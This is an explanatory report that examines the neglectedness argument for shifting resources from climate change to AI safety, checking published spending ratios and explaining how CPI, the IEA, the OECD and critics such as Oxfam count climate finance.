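# Spending on Climate Change and on AI Safety: Does the Gap Justify Moving Resources to AI?

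## What is the neglectedness argument, and how is it applied to climate change and AI?

Governments, companies and donors spend far more on addressing climate change than on reducing the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Climate finance is the money that people invest or spend on cutting greenhouse gas emissions or coping with their effects, whatever their motive, and it totals well over a trillion dollars a year. AI safety spending is money spent specifically to reduce the risk of severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. One generous recent estimate, which covers research on keeping AI systems under control, is about a billion dollars a year, and older estimates are far lower. Many people infer from this gap that the next dollar, or the next career, will do more good in AI safety than in climate work.

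The neglectedness argument is that an extra dollar goes further on a more neglected problem, meaning one that already receives fewer resources. It comes mainly from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The argument's best-known advocate is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice.

Work on climate change divides into mitigation, which reduces emissions or removes greenhouse gases from the air, and adaptation, which reduces the harm from warming. Mitigation includes building solar and wind farms, replacing petrol cars with electric ones, finding cleaner ways to make cement, and campaigning for regulations and subsidies that speed up these changes. Adaptation includes flood defences and buildings that stay bearable in extreme heat. A lot of this work is construction, which is expensive, and private investors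 pay for much of it because they expect to earn the money back. An obvious measure of progress is how many tonnes of greenhouse gas the world emits.

AI safety work consists mostly of research and policy. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi, 2025) lists the main kinds. Technical researchers train AI models to follow rules, test them for dangerous abilities, try to understand what happens inside them (interpretability), and design monitoring that would stop a model from doing damage even if its aims were bad. Policy researchers and advocates draft auditing standards, liability laws, controls on computing hardware and international agreements. The field has no measure of progress equivalent to the tonne of carbon dioxide. People working in it disagree radically about what needs doing, and find it hard to tell whether they are making progress.

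### The argument in four lines

1. The world spends far more each year on climate change than on AI safety.
2. Returns diminish: each further dollar spent on a problem achieves less than the one before.
3. The two problems are comparable in importance and in tractability, meaning how readily effort turns into progress.
4. So the next dollar does more good in AI safety.

Line 2 assumes that people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example of mass immunisation of children, which is extremely effective, but which governments and large foundations already pursue vigorously. A new donor is therefore less likely to find a top opportunity there. 80,000 Hours also argues that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so every doubling of resources brings the same gain. It allows for exceptions at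 very small scales and inside single organisations.

It also adds a condition that people who repeat the argument tend to leave out. Low spending is a good sign only if other people have bad reasons for staying away, and sometimes they have good ones. For example, very few institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing, and one explanation is that many scientists think the problem is too hard to make progress on.

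Line 3 is a simplification, because the argument's main advocates don't believe the problems are comparable. 80,000 Hours thinks AI is a much larger threat to human survival. In its 2022 profile *Climate change*, Benjamin Hilton guesses that climate change adds something like a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction, almost all of it by worsening other dangers such as war. But the profile also rates climate change as easier to make progress on than many other catastrophic risks. A reader who cares mostly about harm to poor people this century may weigh the two problems quite differently, and comparing spending won't settle that disagreement. Treating the problems as comparable is still useful, because it isolates how much the spending gap alone contributes to the argument.

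### The three factors and their units

The argument is based on the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework, which estimates the good done by an extra dollar as the product of three factors. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs. That project later became Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed a quantitative version in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted it, calling importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". Coefficient Giving is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and has also been 80,000 Hours' largest funder.

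*Against neglectedness* (2017), a critique by a forum user called Arepo, sets the factors out with their units:

| Factor | Plain question | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Importance (scale) | How much good would it do to solve the problem? | good done ÷ % of the problem solved |
| Tractability (solvability) | How much of the problem would more resources solve? | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources |
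| Neglectedness | How much does one more dollar add to the resources? | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar |

Multiplying the three factors cancels out "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", leaving good done per extra dollar.

Suppose that solving a hypothetical problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, so each 1% solved is worth 10 units. Doubling the resources spent on it would solve 10% of it, so if the gain is spread evenly, each 1% increase in resources solves 0.1%. If the world already spends $100 million a year on the problem, an extra $1 million is a 1% increase, which solves 0.1% of the problem and does 1 unit of good. If the world already spends $1 trillion a year, the same $1 million is a 0.0001% increase and does 0.0001 units of good. With importance and tractability held equal, the extra $1 million does 10,000 times as much good in the field with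 the smaller budget, the same as the ratio of the two budgets.

This is why advocates care so much about the size of the gap. But the multiplication holds for any problem, because it only expands a fraction, so it can't show that returns diminish. The argument depends on the assumption that the middle factor stays the same as a field grows, which fails where returns are constant or increasing. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, and two colleagues later proposed a variant for such cases that replaces neglectedness with a measure of how existing work changes the value of further work.

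The middle factor, solvability, is also easy to misread. 80,000 Hours first scored it qualitatively but later switched to asking what share of a problem would be solved by doubling the resources spent on it, as *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explained. Doubling AI safety spending would take another billion dollars, on the generous estimate above, while doubling climate finance would take more than a trillion. Calling the two problems equally solvable in this sense therefore means that an extra billion dollars would solve as large a share of the AI problem as more than a trillion would solve of the climate problem. That may be right, but it is a much stronger claim than "both problems look about equally hard", which is how most people would understand it.

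People also disagree about how solvable climate change is. 80,000 Hours' first climate profile, from 2016, gave it 4 out of 8 for solvability, meaning that doubling direct effort would solve about 1% of the problem. Martin Hare Robertson, in *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile* (2019), thought the true figure lay between 10% and 100% and proposed 10% to be cautious. Raising the estimate from 1% to 10% cuts the apparent advantage of AI safety tenfold.

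### How the comparison has been made

80,000 Hours' *New report* (2016) announced that first profile, which dealt with the small chance of extreme warming. The profile treated spending more carefully than later work did. As Hare Robertson quotes it, the profile put total climate spending at $100 billion to $1,000 billion a year, but reduced this to an "effective" $10 billion to $100 billion because much of the money would have been spent for other reasons, much did not target extreme risks, and some was badly allocated.

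Hilton's 2022 profile replaced this with an undiscounted estimate that current spending is likely over $640 billion a year. The figure came from the Climate Policy Initiative, a research group that tracks climate finance, and covered 2019 and 2020. Hilton compared it with $10 million to $50 million for reducing risks from AI, and concluded that an additional person will find it harder to make a difference on the less neglected problem. The page still carried these figures in July 2026.

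80,000 Hours had already updated other pages by then. In *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*, published in October 2024, it raised the climate figure to $1.265 trillion and moved climate change out of its list of the most pressing problems, partly because it was less neglected than other problems. It reasoned that the 100,000th person to work on an issue will probably have a smaller impact than the 100th.

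The most recent wording of the argument is in 80,000 Hours' career guide. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives $1.6 trillion for all climate finance and $6–10 billion for climate philanthropy, and says that probably about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control (getting AI systems to act as intended, and limiting the damage if they don't). It ranks loss of control of advanced AI among its top three problems and climate change in a lower group. A chart in the guide gives different figures, $100 billion for climate change and $1 billion for AI alignment and control. An endnote explains that the chart counts only government and grant funding, which excludes the trillion-plus of climate finance, and uses a high estimate for AI to be conservative.

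Many others make the argument, but not independently of 80,000 Hours. Benjamin Todd's essay *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* is adapted from the same book as the text of the 80,000 Hours career guide. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Climate Change* repeats the $640 billion figure and refers readers to 80,000 Hours for the sources.

One commenter on an effective altruism forum compared roughly $500 billion a year of climate-related financing with the $140 million that Open Philanthropy had given to AI risk "over all time", and put the ratio at around 10,000. Those figures give a ratio of about 3,600. A bigger problem is that the comparison divides an annual figure by a cumulative one, so the ratio would shrink every year that Open Philanthropy kept giving, even if annual climate financing and its own annual giving stayed the same.

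Correcting the second mistake widens the gap. If Open Philanthropy had spread its $140 million evenly over five years, it would have given $28 million a year, and the ratio would be about 18,000. But this counts only one funder, and adding the others would lower the ratio. The commenter also noted that most of the $140 million went to two organisations, OpenAI and a policy centre called CSET, where safety was only part of the work or hardly any of it. The comment's conclusion that AI safety was much more neglected therefore still holds, but its ratio is wrong.

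Put side by side, the published figures give ratios that differ by a factor of several hundred:

| Where the figures come from | Climate change | AI safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2022 climate profile | over $640 billion a year | $10–50 million a year | about 13,000 to 64,000 |
| Forum comment | $500 billion a year | $140 million in total | about 3,600 (stated as 10,000) |
| 80,000 Hours, career guide, all climate finance against the chart's AI figure | $1.6 trillion | $1 billion | 1,600 |
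| 80,000 Hours, career guide chart | $100 billion | $1 billion | 100 |

Some of the spread reflects real growth in AI safety spending, but most of the difference between the last two rows comes from which spending they count. The 80,000 Hours framework recommends scoring only "direct effort", the work of groups consciously focused on a problem, and accounting for everything else in the solvability score. AI safety spending figures follow that rule, but climate finance figures don't, because they include spending regardless of motive. The chart's $100 billion is more comparable to the AI safety figures.

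A ratio of 100 would still support the argument if the two problems were comparable in importance and tractability, but it leaves much less room for error than a ratio of 64,000. Overestimating AI safety's relative importance and tractability by a factor of ten each would cancel the whole advantage at a ratio of 100, but would only reduce a ratio of 64,000 to 640.

Every ratio in the table compares totals, but line 4 of the argument is about marginal return, the good done by the next dollar. That can differ from the average return on money already spent, even within a single field. Hilton's profile points out that cars produce only about four times the emissions of cement, yet electric cars get far more than four times the attention. A donor can't infer much about what research on cleaner cement would achieve from the trillion dollars going to solar farms and electric cars. In AI safety,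 what the next dollar achieves depends on whether there are good projects that need money and people able to run them. A field with a small budget may have many excellent unfunded proposals, or it may have already funded every good idea it has.

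## How much money goes to climate change each year?

By the most detailed count, climate finance was about $2 trillion in 2024. The official figure that governments argue over at UN climate talks is $136.7 billion for the same year, about a fifteenth as much. Both figures can be correct because countries have never agreed on a universal definition of "climate finance" (Climate Funds Update, 2026), so each organisation that publishes a total has had to choose its own.

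### How the Climate Policy Initiative builds its total

The $2 trillion figure comes from the Climate Policy Initiative (CPI), the research group whose older figures 80,000 Hours used in its 2022 climate profile. CPI's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes et al., 2026) combines more than 30 data sources covering public and private money, both within and between countries. CPI tries to count each new investment once, at its full cost. It includes policy work and training that make climate projects possible, but excludes resales of existing assets, as well as guarantees and insurance, which may never pay out.

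Suppose a company builds a solar farm for $100 million, using $30 million of its own money and a $70 million bank loan. A development bank guarantees half the loan. Three years later, a pension fund buys the finished farm for $120 million. CPI would count $100 million in total. It excludes the guarantee because it may never be paid out, and the sale because it only changes who owns the farm.

CPI also records money when investors commit it, not when builders spend it. If construction takes three years, the whole $100 million can appear in the year of the deal. Motive doesn't matter either, so the full price of an electric car counts even if the buyer chose it only because it is cheap to run.

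Under these rules, the total for 2024 was $2,008 billion. Mitigation received $1,907 billion, or 95%, and adaptation $64 billion. Another $36 billion went to projects with both benefits, such as restoring mangroves, which absorb carbon and protect coasts from floods. Energy, transport and buildings received about 90% of the total. Purchases of battery electric vehicles account for nearly $400 billion, which is nearly 80% of the transport money and roughly a fifth of global climate finance.

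The money is also concentrated geographically. Advanced economies and China together received $1,559 billion, while the least developed countries received $36 billion. About 85% of the total stayed in the country where it was raised.

For 2025, CPI estimates a total of $2.06 trillion, about 2.5% more than in 2024. That would be slower growth than the 6% in 2024 and 30% in 2021. The 2025 estimate is much less certain than the one for 2024, because only five of CPI's 22 datasets had complete figures for 2025, and those five had supplied 22% of the total in earlier years. For most of the rest, CPI applied growth rates published by other organisations or extended past trends. Where it couldn't do either with confidence, it assumed no change.

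Abraham and colleagues say the slowdown may partly reflect falling costs. CPI counts dollars, and solar panels and batteries keep getting cheaper. If developers install the same number of panels at a lower price, climate finance falls even though the world is doing as much as before. But Abraham and colleagues also report that in China, uncertainty over new pricing rules for renewable power held back investment in large solar and wind farms.

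### Why the International Energy Agency gets nearly the same answer

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, publishes its own estimate of clean energy investment. For 2024 it comes to $2,031 billion once fossil fuels are set aside, within about 1% of CPI's total. That looks like strong confirmation. But Abraham and colleagues also publish a line-by-line comparison, and the contents turn out to be quite different:

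| Billion dollars, 2024 | CPI | IEA |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable power and low-emission fuels | 899 | 780 |
| Nuclear and other clean power | excluded | 72 |
| Energy storage | 51 | 57 |
| Electricity grids | 1 | 388 |
| Energy efficiency and other end uses in buildings and industry | 386 | 418 |
| Transport | 492 | 312 |
| Adaptation and dual-benefit projects | 100 | excluded |
| Land use, waste and other mitigation | 76 | excluded |
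| **Published total, without fossil fuels** | **2,008** | **2,031** |

(This version merges some of CPI's rows. The rows fall a few billion dollars short of the published totals, as they do in the original.)

Grids account for the largest difference between the two totals. A new power line may carry electricity from wind farms, coal plants or both, and it is often hard to say how much of the line was built for the wind farms. CPI therefore counts only lines that connect exclusively to renewable power, which come to $1 billion. The IEA's total includes $388 billion for grids.

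In transport, by contrast, CPI counts more than the IEA. CPI includes railways and other public transport and counts the full cost of an electric vehicle, while the IEA counts only the incremental cost, the extra that a buyer pays for the efficient vehicle. If an electric car sells for $35,000 and a comparable petrol car for $30,000, CPI records $35,000 and the IEA $5,000. If the electric car's price fell to $30,000, CPI would record $30,000 and the IEA nothing.

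The IEA and CPI also count money at different times. The IEA tracks capital expenditure, the money firms spend on building things, while CPI tracks commitments. In a growing industry, each year's commitments tend to exceed that year's spending, which may partly explain why CPI's figure for renewable power is higher.

So the close match between the two totals is mostly luck, because the differences within them nearly cancel. The IEA's figures for nuclear, storage, grids and efficiency are $497 billion higher altogether, and CPI's figures for all other categories are $475 billion higher.

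To see roughly how much the choice of boundary matters, we can add up the smaller figure in every row, counting exclusions as zero, and then the larger. The totals are about $1.5 trillion and $2.5 trillion. Neither is a proper estimate, because each mixes two ways of counting. But judging by the gap between them, reasonable definitions of climate finance could give totals up to $1 trillion apart. That matters less than it sounds for the comparison with AI safety, because climate spending would still be 1,500 to 2,500 times as large as $1 billion of AI safety spending.

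### Two more global totals

BloombergNEF, an energy research company, puts investment in the energy transition at $2.3 trillion for 2025, somewhat above CPI's estimate for that year. The two organisations differ in what they count, but both find that growth has slowed since the early 2020s. BloombergNEF also reported a 9.5% fall in renewable energy investment in 2025.

The Standing Committee on Finance of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) also estimates total climate finance in an assessment every two years, and the seventh came out in October 2026. According to Climate Solutions News' *Global Climate Finance Hits $1.9tn a Year* (2026), the seventh assessment puts climate finance at an average of $1.9 trillion a year in 2023 and 2024, up 32% on the previous two years. CPI's figures for the same years average $1.95 trillion, also up 32%.

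These four totals share some of their sources, so they are not independent measurements. CPI takes data on energy efficiency from the IEA and data on renewable energy from BloombergNEF. Its definition of climate finance follows the UN committee's, and the identical growth rates suggest that the UN assessment and CPI rely on much of the same data. An error in the shared data would probably affect several totals at once. The agreement is better evidence that the organisations have added up similar records correctly than that the records are complete.

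### What is missing, and how past years change

CPI itself thinks that its records are incomplete. It has trouble capturing what governments spend on climate measures at home, what developing countries invest in one another, and what private companies spend on adaptation or on anything outside energy. Its annex gives provisional estimates for three items that the main total omits:

- $121 billion for electricity grids, if CPI counted new connections and upgrades that help renewable power and not just dedicated lines.
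- $102 billion for metro systems. Construction data for 2024 weren't available, so this extends the trend of earlier years. CPI also hasn't yet worked out what share of metro spending should count as climate finance.
- $17–25 billion for household spending on adaptation.

Adding all three would raise the 2024 total to about $2.25 trillion.

Adaptation spending is hard to measure, as CPI's household estimate shows. CPI looked at 73 products that people might buy to cope with a changing climate, such as surface drains, rainwater tanks and wildfire insurance. It estimated that households spent between $17 billion and $78 billion a year, depending on whose market estimates it used and how likely a product had to be to serve that purpose before it was counted. Even the low end would add about a quarter to the $64 billion of adaptation finance in the main total, so $64 billion looks more like a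 minimum than a best guess.

The adaptation figure for 2024 also reflects a change of method. CPI used to count some projects entirely as dual benefit even when it could separate their parts, such as a renewable power plant with added weatherproofing. It now splits them, but only in the 2024 data, and this moved $5.4 billion into adaptation. Without the change, adaptation finance that year would have been about $59 billion.

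CPI revises earlier years too, as it finds new sources and corrects its assumptions. Its 2025 edition put 2019 at $900 billion, and the 2026 edition puts it at $1,000 billion. The estimate for 2021 rose by $88 billion, while the one for 2023 fell by $12 billion. (These numbers come from a chart in the report. A footnote gives an average increase of $50 billion a year for 2019 to 2021, but the chart implies $88 billion.)

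The changes add up over several editions. TNPSC Thervupettagam's *Global landscape of climate finance 2023*, a summary of CPI's 2023 edition, gives an average of $653 billion a year for 2019 and 2020. CPI's current average for those years is $1,011 billion, 55% higher, because CPI now counts more of the investment made then.

Comparing figures from old and new editions overstates growth, because some of the increase comes from better counting. The old figure of $653 billion and the new figure of $2,008 billion for 2024 suggest that climate finance tripled in about five years. CPI's current series, which applies the same methods to every year, shows that it doubled.

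The revisions also strengthen the neglectedness argument. The $640 billion in 80,000 Hours' 2022 climate profile covered 2019 and 2020, and is now far too low even for those years. Replacing it with CPI's current figure, while leaving the profile's AI figures unchanged, would raise the profile's ratio from about 13,000–64,000 to about 20,000–100,000.

### The much smaller official figure

In 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt. They later extended the promise to 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, tracks the total at the donors' request. The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) gives totals of $115.9 billion for 2022, $132.8 billion for 2023 and $136.7 billion for 2024. On this measure,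 the donors met the goal two years late, then exceeded it by more than 30% in each of the next two years.

The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024* divides the total into four components. The two public components, money that donor governments provide directly and money that reaches developing countries through development banks and climate funds, together came to $101.6 billion in 2024. Export credits, which governments offer to help their own companies sell abroad, added $4.6 billion. Private investment that public money helped bring in added another $30.5 billion.

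Developing countries partly own the development banks, so the OECD counts only the share of each bank's climate lending that it attributes to developed countries. For the World Bank's main lending arm, that share is 71.3%, so a $100 million climate loan adds $71.3 million to the total. For the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, it is 28.6%. In 2024, development banks provided $71.3 billion of climate finance, and the OECD counted $50.5 billion of it.

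The OECD total leaves out most climate finance in developing countries, including their domestic spending, what they give or lend to each other, and private investment made without public support. By CPI's count, China and other emerging and developing economies received about $1.16 trillion in 2024, more than eight times the OECD total.

The two organisations' figures can move in opposite directions. In 2024 the OECD's total rose by 3%, while CPI's figure for international public finance fell by 6%, to about $198 billion. These results are compatible because CPI includes money that moves between two rich countries or between two developing ones, and the OECD includes private money that CPI counts in a separate category.

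### What the critics dispute

Critics of the OECD's totals object mainly to its counting rules, especially for loans, and few dispute its arithmetic. The OECD counts a loan at face value, the same as a grant of that size, even though the borrower has to pay it back. Loans made up 73% of public climate finance in 2023 and 67% in 2024, according to OECD figures in Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026).

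The usual alternative to face value is the grant equivalent, which counts only the subsidy within the loan. Suppose the market rate is 6% and a donor lends $100 million at 2%, with the whole sum due after ten years. The borrower saves $4 million a year in interest. Ten years of those savings, discounted at 6%, are worth about $29 million today, which is the loan's grant equivalent. If the donor charged the full market rate, the grant equivalent would be zero.

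Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by around $100 billion* (2026) applies this method to the 2024 figures and also marks down projects where Oxfam thinks donors have exaggerated the climate benefit. Oxfam estimates the "true value" at $33–45 billion, of which $15–18 billion was for adaptation.

Oxfam compares this estimate with the full $137 billion to get its headline gap of around $100 billion. That is a little unfair, since the $137 billion includes private investment that the OECD never presented as a gift from governments. Oxfam's estimate is between 31% and 42% of the $106 billion it reports for public finance, so the gap is still large. The adjustment for exaggerated climate benefits also depends on Oxfam's judgement in a way that the interest calculation doesn't.

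The grant equivalent measures how much a donor gave up, while face value measures how much money was available to build something like a wind farm, because a loan pays for turbines just as well as a grant does.

A second dispute is over money that donors have promised but not yet paid. Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026), in *The Climate Finance Files*, matched donors' commitments to records of actual payments. They began with the OECD's $136.7 billion and took off:

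1. $35.1 billion of export credits and private finance, which have no payment records. That left the $101.6 billion of public finance.
2. $11.9 billion that the OECD counts but that doesn't appear in the donors' own project records.
3. $29.2 billion by which commitments in 2024 exceeded payments.

This left $60.4 billion that Rivera and colleagues could trace as paid. Much of the missing $41 billion doesn't reflect broken promises. They estimate that $13–16 billion of it is due in later years, because large projects take years to build and commitments have been growing. Four development banks, including the World Bank's private-sector arm, don't publish payments for individual projects, so some of the money may have been paid without a public record, and the $60.4 billion is best read as a minimum.

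The third complaint is that donors relabel ordinary aid. If a government moves $1 billion of aid from health programmes to flood defences, climate finance rises by $1 billion and total aid doesn't change. Hijauku's *New OECD figures show climate finance reaching $136.7bn in 2024* reports campaigners' concern that this is happening more as aid budgets shrink. The extent is hard to establish because nobody can observe what donors would have spent without the climate target. Donors can also count projects generously as climate finance without moving any money. Rivera and colleagues found that a single high-speed railway in India accounted for more climate finance than all the off-grid solar and mini-grid projects in developing countries combined.

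India has been among the strongest critics of the official count. In 2015 its finance ministry rejected an early OECD estimate of $57 billion a year for 2013 and 2014, arguing that the only hard number was the $2.2 billion that dedicated climate funds had actually paid out. That measure is very narrow because it excludes everything governments and development banks provide outside those funds. But the ministry's complaint about counting promises as payments resembles one that Rivera and colleagues tried to quantify a decade later.

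Eurodad, a European network that campaigns on debt and development, objects in *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* (2026) that the OECD counts export credits, which it says mainly benefit companies in rich countries. This is fair, although export credits are only 3% of the total. Eurodad also says that the OECD's definition of a developing country excludes several small island states that are highly vulnerable to climate change. The OECD's published lists seem to contradict this. The OECD also accepts countries that the UN climate convention treats as developing, so its lists include the Bahamas, Barbados, and Antigua and Barbuda, even though none of them qualifies for official aid.

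All these figures are for 2024, and climate finance from rich to poor countries has probably fallen since then. Total foreign aid fell by 23% in 2025, the steepest annual drop on record, and CPI expects climate finance from national development agencies and banks to have fallen too. *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) found that new public pledges to developing countries were down by more than 70% in 2026. Actual spending may fall less, and more slowly, than pledges. The OECD won't have figures for 2025 until 2027 at the earliest.

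### Which figure to quote

The right number depends on the claim that a writer wants to support:

| Purpose | Reasonable figure |
|---|---|
| All investment in mitigation and adaptation, whatever the motive | About $2 trillion a year (published totals run from $1.9 to $2.3 trillion) |
| Growth in that investment | Doubled between 2019 and 2024, from $1.0 to $2.0 trillion, using only CPI's latest series |
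| Adaptation worldwide | At least $64 billion in 2024, or $100 billion with dual-benefit projects |
| Climate finance from developed to developing countries, as officially counted | $137 billion in 2024, of which $102 billion was public |
| The part of that public money that researchers can trace as paid | $60 billion in 2024, as a minimum |
| What it cost the donors, after allowing for repayment of loans | $33–45 billion in 2024, on Oxfam's estimate |

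People usually compare AI safety spending with the figure in the first row. That figure is a sound estimate of how much the world invests in things that reduce emissions or help people adapt to climate change. But unlike the AI safety figures, it includes spending regardless of motive, and a writer who compares the two should say so in the same sentence.

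## Should profitable clean-energy investment count as spending on climate change?

Some of the $2 trillion comes from people who may never have given the climate a thought, such as bankers who lend to a solar farm because they expect a good return. Whether their money belongs in a comparison with AI safety depends on the counting rule, and there are three plausible ones:

- Full cost: count the whole price of anything with a climate benefit.
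- Extra cost: count only what the clean option costs beyond the conventional alternative.
- Additional spending: count only spending that would not have happened without concern about climate change, or without policy made because of it.

### One car and one solar farm

The rules can give very different amounts for the same purchase. In the made-up example of the $35,000 electric car described earlier, whose petrol equivalent costs $30,000, the extra cost is $5,000. The additional spending depends on what the buyer would have done without, say, a government subsidy. It is zero if they would have bought the electric car anyway, and $35,000 if they would have kept an old car. If they would have bought the petrol car, it is $5,000, because they would have spent the other $30,000 on a car either way.

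Suppose a solar farm costs $100 million to build, and a gas plant that produces the same electricity costs $70 million. The extra cost of building the solar farm is $30 million, but the gas plant also needs fuel. If a lifetime's supply costs $50 million in today's money, the solar farm is $20 million cheaper overall (ignoring other running costs), so its extra cost is negative.

So anyone who uses the extra-cost rule has to say which costs they mean. *What is climate finance?*, a CPI briefing (Falconer and Stadelmann, 2014), distinguishes the extra cost of building a clean project from its "viability gap", the amount by which its total costs exceed its total revenues. A solar farm can cost more to build than a gas plant and still have no viability gap.

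| Rule | Electric car | Solar farm |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost | $35,000 | $100 million |
| Extra cost | $5,000 | $30 million to build, but below zero over its lifetime |
| Additional spending | $0, $5,000 or $35,000 | $0, $30 million or $100 million |

The solar farm's additional spending has three possible figures because the developer might otherwise have built the same solar farm, the gas plant, or nothing. Additional spending can therefore be larger than the extra cost. It is also the hardest of the three measures to estimate, because it depends on what people would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe.

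The main trackers count the full cost of some investments and only the extra cost of others. Climate Policy Initiative counts the full cost of cars and solar farms, but the methodology for its *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (2025) counts only the extra cost of new energy-efficient equipment in buildings. The IEA counts the full cost of a power plant but only the extra cost of an efficient car. According to the IEA's *Tracking energy investment*, the agency compares efficient equipment with the local market average and ignores cases where the cleaner choice requires less investment, so savings in one place never offset extra costs in another.

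CPI reasonably prefers full cost because, as Falconer and Stadelmann explain, it wants to track total climate investment, not just the extra cost over a hypothetical high-carbon alternative. That helps someone judge whether the world is building enough clean infrastructure, but it is less useful to a donor. An $80,000 electric SUV adds as much to climate finance as two $40,000 hatchbacks, though it probably replaces only one petrol car.

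Transport totals depend heavily on which rule is used. BloombergNEF, which includes vehicle purchases, put investment in electrified transport at $893 billion in 2025, up 21% from 2024, according to the energy trade magazine New Energy World. That implies about $740 billion for 2024, compared with CPI's $492 billion and the IEA's $312 billion for transport.

### Who supplied the $2 trillion

CPI records who supplied the money and in what form, but not why they did it. The figures that Abraham and colleagues give for 2024 can be grouped like this:

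| Source | Billion dollars, 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial banks and other commercial financial institutions | 572 | 28% |
| Households | 333 | 17% |
| Corporations | 327 | 16% |
| State-owned companies and financial institutions | 329 | 16% |
| Development banks and international climate funds | 283 | 14% |
| Governments | 140 | 7% |
| Others, including philanthropies, investment funds and export credit agencies | 24 | 1% |
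| **Total** | **2,008** | |

The first three rows add up to $1,232 billion, 61% of the total. Abraham and colleagues describe the investments of commercial institutions and corporations as "profit-driven", and attribute 75% of the growth in private climate finance since 2019 to them. Household purchases account for the rest. Households spent $111 billion on electric cars and $87 billion on small solar systems in 2024, and much of the remainder went on things like heat pumps and efficient appliances.

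The split between household and bank spending depends partly on accounting. If a family pays $10,000 towards an electric car and borrows $25,000, the loan counts as the bank's money. Households therefore decided how to spend some of the $572 billion from commercial institutions.

CPI also divides the same $2,008 billion by financial instrument. Grants came to $134 billion. Concessional public debt, meaning public loans on easier terms than the market offers, came to $51 billion. Together they make up 9% of the total. Another $296 billion was public lending without concessional terms. Nearly all of the remaining $1.5 trillion was commercial lending, equity, or money that companies and households spent from their own resources or borrowed on their own account. (These amounts overlap with those in the table. A government grant, for example, appears under governments in one breakdown and under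 grants in the other.)

The $185 billion of grants and concessional loans includes some money spent for reasons other than the climate, and leaves out some money spent for the climate's sake.

### Why no line measures additional spending

A lot of private spending on clean energy happens because of government policy. In 2024, American households could claim a tax credit for 30% of the cost of an efficient heat pump, up to $2,000 a year. India subsidises rooftop solar panels and offers cheap loans for them. The European Union makes power companies pay for their emissions, which makes wind farms more attractive relative to coal plants, even without grants.

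CPI's totals also leave out some of the most important subsidies. Suppose the $100 million solar farm would earn only $90 million over its lifetime at market prices, in today's money. The developer builds it because the government offers a feed-in tariff, a guaranteed higher price for the electricity, worth another $15 million. CPI records the $100 million of investment, which may all be commercial, but not the $15 million, because that money pays back an investment it has already counted. This avoids double counting, as Falconer and Stadelmann point out, but it also makes a project that depends on the subsidy look like an ordinary commercial one.

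The recent slowdown in China suggests that such support still matters. Uncertainty about new pricing rules gave investors reason to hesitate because the rules could affect how profitable solar and wind farms there would be.

Public money doesn't always increase clean-energy investment, however. If a state bank lends to a solar farm that a commercial bank would have financed, the loan adds little or nothing. About 80% of public finance for clean energy in 2024 went to wind and solar power, which Abraham and colleagues consider commercially viable. They advise public funders not to compete with private investors in mature markets.

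Even a grant made purely for climate reasons can be larger than the additional spending it causes. Suppose 100 people each receive a $5,000 subsidy for the electric car above, and 60 of them would have bought it anyway. The government spends $500,000. The subsidy leads the other 40 to switch from petrol cars, so total spending on cars rises by 40 × $5,000 = $200,000. The remaining $300,000 makes the car cheaper for the 60 who would have bought it anyway.

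Another problem with Climate Policy Initiative's grant figure is that its 2025 method counts every public charging point for electric cars as a government grant, which assumes that governments paid for all of them.

Some policies that reduce emissions also have little to do with climate change. In 2024, Ethiopia moved to halt imports of petrol and diesel cars, mainly because imported fuel was expensive and the country had plenty of renewable electricity. In Pakistan, small solar systems accounted for 86% of all climate finance that year. Abraham and colleagues say such systems are popular in developing countries where the grid is unreliable and electricity is expensive. All the money spent for these reasons counts towards the $2 trillion, but little of it would count as additional spending.

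There is some indirect evidence that public climate commitments don't drive private investment. *The New Architects of Climate Action* (2026), a policy brief from the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, reports that many companies and financial institutions have backed away from formal climate commitments while investment has continued. This doesn't show that the investment would have continued without climate policy, because many subsidies, carbon prices and building standards remained in place.

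### 80,000 Hours' tenfold discount

80,000 Hours' 2016 climate profile came closer than the later ones to counting only additional spending. It cut its estimate from $100–1,000 billion a year to an "effective" $10–100 billion because much of the spending would have happened for other reasons, was not focused on extreme risks, or was poorly allocated.

Only the first of these reasons concerns additionality. If a government spends $1 billion purely because of climate change and wastes it, the spending is additional but ineffective. The profile doesn't state how much of the discount came from each reason, so its lower range isn't an estimate of additional spending.

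The point about extreme risks is also hard to reconcile with what the profile said elsewhere. As quoted in the *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile*, it said that cutting emissions disproportionately reduces the risk of extreme warming, and that most existing climate funding was therefore going to "a quite reasonable strategy" for dealing with that risk. If so, there was little reason to discount the money for lack of focus.

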